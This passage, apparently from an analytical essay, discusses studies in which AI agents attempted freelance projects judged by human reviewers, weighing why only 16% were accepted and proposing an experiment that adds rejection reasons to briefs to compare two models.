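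The automatic client and the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments strongly support the checking explanation. It better explains why a person remains at the end of the process than why the work is bad. If people accept 16% of an agent's projects, a perfect automatic checker would save the client some time but would not improve the other 84%.

These studies are a weak test of the idea that people disagree about what is good, because the researchers chose projects with an accepted professional result to compare against. No judge had to decide, for example, how a doctor should weigh a longer life against being able to walk. The studies also provide almost no evidence about whether cost and liability keep good work from being used, since most of this work wasn't good enough to use.

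A 16% acceptance rate is reason enough for a client not to hand over an entire animation, but it doesn't explain why a company stops an agent after five steps in a job the agent does well, such as looking up a patient's insurance cover.

The most useful missing experiment would repeat the freelance projects while varying both the model and the brief. The judges had to justify each rejection in writing, so researchers could add those complaints to the original briefs as requirements and have Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 attempt both versions. If Opus with the longer brief matched Fable with the shorter one, much of what looks like better skill would be better guessing about what the client wanted. The complaint about the eight-second video would add no new requirement, however, because the original brief already specified the length.
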